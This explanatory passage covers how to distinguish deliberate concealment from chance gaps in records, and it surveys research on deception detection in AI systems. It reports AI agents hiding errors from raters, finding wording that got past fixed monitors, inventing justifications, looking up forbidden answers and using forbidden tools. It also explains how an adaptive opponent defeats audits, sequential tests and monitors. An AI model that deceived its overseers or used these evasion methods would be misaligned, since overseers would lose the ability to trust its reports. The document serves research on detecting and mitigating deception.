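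The rater can change the incentive by inspecting some installations directly. If the rater still gives 1 for a clean log and inspects one installation in ten, a hidden failure receives 1 nine times in ten. The penalty for a failure found on inspection must be at least 9 to remove the incentive to hide it, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the rater inspects half the installations, a penalty of 1 is enough. Either change would affect how often the assistant suppresses errors only after more training.

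## Telling concealment from chance in a record of behaviour

A rater who inspects installations finds out which failures the assistant hid. Someone who has only the logs must guess, as must anyone who finds gaps in a record without knowing the cause. A jammed signal and a flat battery leave the same gap, but only a rival who jams the signal will adjust to how the observer responds.

### One record, two explanations

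Suppose the storeroom manager has records for 1,000 days. They show the weather outside for every day, but the thermometer inside sent no reading on 200 days. A rival may be jamming the signal only when the room is hot, or the transmitter may fail more often when the weather is warm, whatever the temperature in the room.

| Weather | Recorded hot | Recorded cool | Blank | Hot blanks if a rival jams | Hot blanks if the transmitter fails |
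|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 120 | 180 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 50 | 450 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The rival would have to jam the transmitter on 100 of the 220 hot days in warm weather and 100 of the 150 in mild weather. If the transmitter failed by chance instead, it would have to fail on 25% of warm days and 17% of mild ones. The blanks would then divide between hot and cool in the same proportions as the recorded days with the same weather, so 40 of the 100 blanks in warm weather (120/300) would be hot. Both explanations fit the recorded numbers exactly, but the room was hot on 370 days if the rival caused the blanks and on 220 if chance did. A longer record wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same proportions.

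Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that any model in which gaps depend on the missing values has a counterpart that fits the data equally well and in which the data are missing at random. Data are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values, which is coarsening at random applied to incomplete tables. A model of such a table describes how often each pattern of gaps occurs, how the recorded values vary within each pattern, and how the missing values vary given the recorded ones. The data provide evidence only about the first two parts. The counterpart keeps those and replaces the third with a distribution that doesn't depend on whether the value is missing.

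Any test of whether gaps depend on the missing values therefore needs an assumption that the record can't confirm. If the manager assumes temperatures follow a symmetrical bell curve, a shortage of high readings suggests jamming. But if the true curve is lopsided, a thermometer with random gaps would show the same shortage.

Molenberghs and colleagues apply their result to a survey taken a month before Slovenia's 1990 vote on independence. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend, since the government would count staying away as a no. Some answered "don't know". Counting the missing answers as no gives a yes vote of 69%, and counting them as yes gives 90%. Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74% to 89%. Four of these models fitted the survey perfectly but disagreed about the missing answers. All four have the same missing-at-random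 counterpart, which gives 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. The missing-at-random assumption worked well here, but only the vote showed that it did, and one survey can't show whether the assumption would work for records that an opponent may have edited.

Even a complete record might not show whether the blanks were deliberate. Suppose the manager later learns that every blank day was hot. A transmitter that fails only in heat and a rival who jams it only in heat would produce the same complete record.

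### Why pooling looks like a fault

An opponent who pools sends the same signal in every state, just as a dead sensor gives the same reading in every state. In Fuchs and Khargonekar's game, the five informants always tell the police that the drugs are in the community centre. Five informants who knew nothing and repeated a rumour would give the same reports, and the police would find drugs at the centre just as often.

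The warehouse has the same problem. In equilibrium the sensor detects 40% of intruders and sounds on 16% of nights. A poor sensor that detected 40% of intruders on every route would also sound on 16% of nights, and half its alarms would be real.

### Changing the rule and watching the gaps

The observer can try to make the opponent change its behaviour by changing the decision rule or the stakes. Suppose the guard's cost of a search falls from 1 to 0.8. Searching after an alarm then breaks even when the chance of an intruder is 40%, instead of 50%. In the new equilibrium, intruders use the hedge more often, the sensor detects 27% of them instead of 40%, and alarms sound on 13.3% of nights. If the sensor were merely poor, alarms would still sound on 16% of nights.

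This difference is so hard to detect that the guard would need about 1,400 nights at each cost before the expected gap between the two alarm rates reached twice its standard error. A bigger change would take fewer nights to detect. If the guard announces that it will search after every alarm, intruders who believe it always take the hedge, and the alarm rate drops to 10%. About 250 nights under each rule would then be enough, although the pointless searches during the trial would cost the guard about 15.

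The method works only if the opponent learns of the change. It also assumes that nothing else changes at the same time. For example, a manager who inspects the storeroom after every blank may cool it by opening the door, and a heat-sensitive transmitter would then fail less often even with no rival involved.

An intruder who recognises the trial can defeat it by keeping to the old mixture of routes. While the guard searches after every alarm, this earns an average of 4 a raid, compared with 5.5 for always using the hedge. The intruder therefore gives up 1.5 a raid, which is worthwhile if the guard's mistaken conclusion later earns the intruder more than that. Gaps that move are evidence of strategy, but gaps that stay the same don't rule it out, because the opponent may be patient.

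### Other sensors, audits and motives

A second thermometer can show whether the blanks have a common cause. With the rates used earlier (20% of days are hot, and a thermometer fails on 40% of hot days and 5% of cool ones), each thermometer is blank on 12% of days. If their failures were unrelated, both would be blank on 1.4% of days. But heat affects both, so even without a rival both are blank on 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 3.4% of days. A rate of joint blanks well above 3.4% suggests a jammer, or perhaps a power cut. This test assumes the manager knows every ordinary cause the two instruments share. A rival can defeat it by jamming one thermometer at a time, or by capturing both and making their readings agree.

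An audit recovers some of the missing values. If the manager checks five blank days at random and all were hot, the weather-related fault in the table becomes very unlikely, because it would produce this result only about once in 1,000 times. This inference holds only if the audits are a fair sample and the opponent cannot predict them or tamper with what they find. Even if 30 audits find no hidden failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. An opponent waiting for one valuable opportunity can also pass every audit before it comes.

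Knowing the other agent's aims helps predict where the gaps should fall. A rival who wants the stock to spoil should jam on hot days, while one who wants to waste the manager's time might prefer cool days. If no one gains from the gaps, a fault is more likely. This reasoning depends on correctly identifying the other agent's payoffs, which may be private, like the traveller's destination in Rostobaya and colleagues' game. A patient rival can also jam on some days when doing so gains nothing, so that the pattern no longer matches the motive.

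### An opponent who knows the test

An observer who checks a record as it grows can use sequential hypothesis testing. After each observation, the observer updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The test stops when the ratio is high or low enough.

Suppose the guard has announced a search after every alarm and wants to compare an alarm rate of 16% (a poor sensor) with one of 10% (intruders who have all moved to the hedge). Each alarm multiplies the likelihood ratio by 16/10 = 1.6, and each silent night multiplies it by 84/90 = 0.93. If the guard stops when the ratio reaches 20 or 1/20 and the true rate is 16%, the test takes roughly 160 nights on average. But an intruder who knows the two hypotheses can take the hedge 80% of the time. Alarms then sound on 12.8% of nights, and the logarithm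 of the ratio barely changes on average. The test can run far longer without a clear answer, and any answer it gives is wrong because neither hypothesis is true.

Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, put the test statistic into the opponent's own objective. An operator steers a vehicle towards a target speed while an observer sees only its position. The operator can also nudge the position directly, which is never worthwhile for the steering task alone. It expects the observer to test whether the nudges are absent or follow a certain pattern. The operator wants the evidence to favour the pattern, because the observer can safely draw conclusions from the vehicle's path only if there are no nudges. It therefore minimizes

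cost of the task − λ × expected log likelihood ratio

where λ sets how much it cares about misleading the observer. The results for one pattern are:

| λ | Cost of the task | Average log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −97.0 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.1 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.6 |

The operator quadruples its effort, which moves the ratio in the direction it wants. But the average logarithm is still far below zero, so the evidence favours the hypothesis of no nudges. If the nudges follow the pattern at a fraction s of full strength, the average logarithm is proportional to s − ½, so the operator has to exceed half strength before the evidence favours the hypothesis of nudges. The calculation also uses the vehicle's speed, which the actual observer can't see.

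In this model, the observer counters with spies who reveal the operator's chosen pattern and can secretly alter it. If the altered pattern is close to zero, the two hypotheses nearly coincide and the operator has little to gain from nudging. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for large alterations, since these would make the operator suspicious. After two rounds in a simulation, the operator's cost and the likelihood ratio were both close to their values without misdirection. This result depends on the operator accepting the altered pattern each time, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it might not.

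### Teaching a learner the wrong lesson

An observer with no hypotheses to compare may assume that the future will resemble the record. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how an opponent can exploit a learner that makes this assumption. The learner counts how often the opponent has made each move and chooses the reply that would have done best against those counts. The paper compares the opponent to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone bets money and then plays well.

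In one of their games, the opponent plays a or b. The learner wins 1 from the opponent for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, or can abstain for a tiny certain gain. An opponent who announces a fixed random strategy can earn at most 0, by playing a and b with equal probability. Suppose the opponent instead alternates b, a, b, a. Whenever b is ahead in the count, the learner guesses b, but the opponent plays a and wins 1. The counts are then level, so the learner abstains while the opponent plays b, which puts b ahead again. The opponent earns an average of ½ per round for as long as the game lasts.

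Ahmadi and colleagues call the gain over the best announced strategy the deception bonus. It can be arbitrarily large in some games and is zero in others. The learner in the example falsely believes that moves are independent draws from the recorded frequencies, which match a fair coin almost perfectly. The order of the moves reveals the opponent's deception, but this learner ignores the order.

Finding or even approximating the best sequence of moves against a learner who remembers everything is computationally hard in general, even in zero-sum games. This does little to protect the learner in small games, where an opponent can calculate the best sequence exactly. The opponent also doesn't need to know which learner it faces. If it has a list of possible learners with limited memories, and a blank move that gives both players a payoff of zero, it can experiment and still get about half of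 the best possible payoff in a long game with non-negative payoffs. In 500 random games for each setting, the bonus was much larger on average when the players' interests were exactly opposed than when their payoffs were unrelated.

A learner can guard against concealment by modelling an opponent who plans ahead, but it may not be able to reason as deeply as that opponent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes anomaly detection for this case. The victim only has to notice that what it sees doesn't fit its expectations, without working out the deceiver's plan. It may notice too late, though, because a pool shark's early games look just as the victim expects.

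### A definition based on intention

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception in a way that applies to programs as well as people. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent deceives a target about a proposition if

- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision
- the target believes the proposition and it is false
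- the agent doesn't believe it.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. A target believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that it would have been content with the other policy if the outcome had been guaranteed.

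Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees which it does before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium both types defend, and the enemy would attack only an army that retreated. A weak army therefore gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The enemy then acts as though the weak army is strong, and the army knows that this is false, so all three conditions hold.

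A weak army whose retreat was blocked would also defend, and the enemy would see the same thing. It wouldn't be deceiving anyone by this definition, because it had no other policy to choose. The definition separates two cases that look the same in a record, but applying it means finding out what the agent would do if the enemy's response were fixed. Researchers can find this out when the agent is a small program, but it is much harder with a human opponent or a very large system. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a check that runs through every possible situation in a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies.

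The definition also counts more cases as deception than one based on probabilities would. An enemy who knows the equilibrium believes there is a 90% chance that the army is strong, which is correct on average. Ward's definition still counts this as a false belief whenever the army is weak, because the enemy acts as if the army were certain to be strong.

### Lies and errors in language models

A language model that gives a false answer may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates the two by asking a question first in a setting that pressures the model to lie, then three times without the pressure. If the later answers agree with each other but contradict the first, the benchmark counts the first as a lie. If they repeat the same false answer, it counts the model as honest but inaccurate.

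The comparison assumes that the pressure changes what the model reports but not what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give reasons to doubt this. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, as if its belief about itself had changed. In a MASK scenario about a secret service agent, Gemini added descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to mislead a president.

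They also distinguish conditioned behaviour from deception that depends on what the target thinks. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, this suggests a habit. For language models, Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with the target's beliefs.

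Confidence is a poor guide to what a model believes. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), three models followed instructions to give false answers. On average, they put the probability that these answers were true at between 5% and 12%, but their commitment to defending them averaged between 21% and 52%.

Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text). In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. Half of the 163,016 training examples contained a falsehood, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation, so the researchers could label it without guessing what the model believed.

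They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had been trained to have it. Once the models' reasoning was removed, no reader could have told from the text which denial was a lie. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. This result doesn't contradict the limit on what a record of outputs can reveal, because the probe used the models' activations, which aren't part of that record.

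The probes also did slightly better than programs that read only an agent's actions in a test of hidden sabotage. The best probe scored a sabotage step higher than an innocent step 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best of the other programs. But Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect true statements that mislead, so a seller who shows only the best of ten test results would pass. The models also hadn't been trained to avoid these probes, so the error rates may change once the other side adapts, as they may for the lie detector in the honeypot game.

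### A critic that keeps learning

If a trained agent can adapt to a fixed monitor, the monitor can also be trained. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set up a game with an agent, a critic and a verifier. The agent completes a task and receives a reward based on the part of its work that a rater sees. The critic reads the full record of the agent's actions and either describes a deception, citing evidence, or reports that there is none. The verifier, which doesn't learn, checks the critic's claim. A correct accusation earns the critic c, a correct report of no deception earns 0, and anything else costs it c. The agent's payoff is

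reward − λ × verifier's score

In the practical version, the agent pays only when this score is positive, so a false accusation that the verifier rejects doesn't benefit it.

With a perfect verifier, the agent is honest and the critic is accurate in every equilibrium if the penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the rater's limited view. For rewards between 0 and 1, a λ just above 1 is enough when c is 1. The result also holds with an imperfect verifier if its expected score is always off by less than c/2 and the remaining penalty is large enough. When the agent is honest, a correct report should earn 0 and a false accusation −c, so errors smaller than c/2 can't make the false accusation score higher.

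Li and colleagues tested this on small language models that they had first trained for reward alone. In role-play, the agent had made a mistake or was pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asked about it. In a search task, it could secretly look up the correct answers, and in a shopping task it could use forbidden tools. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, were:

| Training | Deceives in role-play | Looks up forbidden answers | Answers correctly without them | Shops successfully without forbidden tools |
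|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Critic that doesn't learn | 97% | 25% | 38% | 81% |
| Critic that learns | 7% | 0% | 47% | 86% |
| Smaller critic that learns | 6% | 0% | 48% | 85% |

A fixed monitor often caught simple deceptions at first. The agent then found wording that got past it, the reward reinforced this wording, and deception rose again. Some agents invented respectable reasons for what they had done, while others admitted doing something but called it an accident when it was deliberate. The trained agent in InfoChess found a similar weakness in opponents whose belief network stayed fixed.

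The evidence is strongest for the forbidden answers, which the learning critic eliminated in all three models tested. In role-play, deception fell to between 6% and 9%, but the margins of error were 17 to 19 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, this result is too close to distinguish from the 18% reached by another method that added general safety training.

The critic can cite only what the record contains, and some coordination between agents may be indistinguishable from benign interaction even in full logs. The guarantee about verifier errors requires the error to stay below c/2 on every possible input, including those that an agent might learn to seek out. But Li and colleagues measured average error rates, which for the weakest of their three verifiers correspond to 0.485c, just under the limit.
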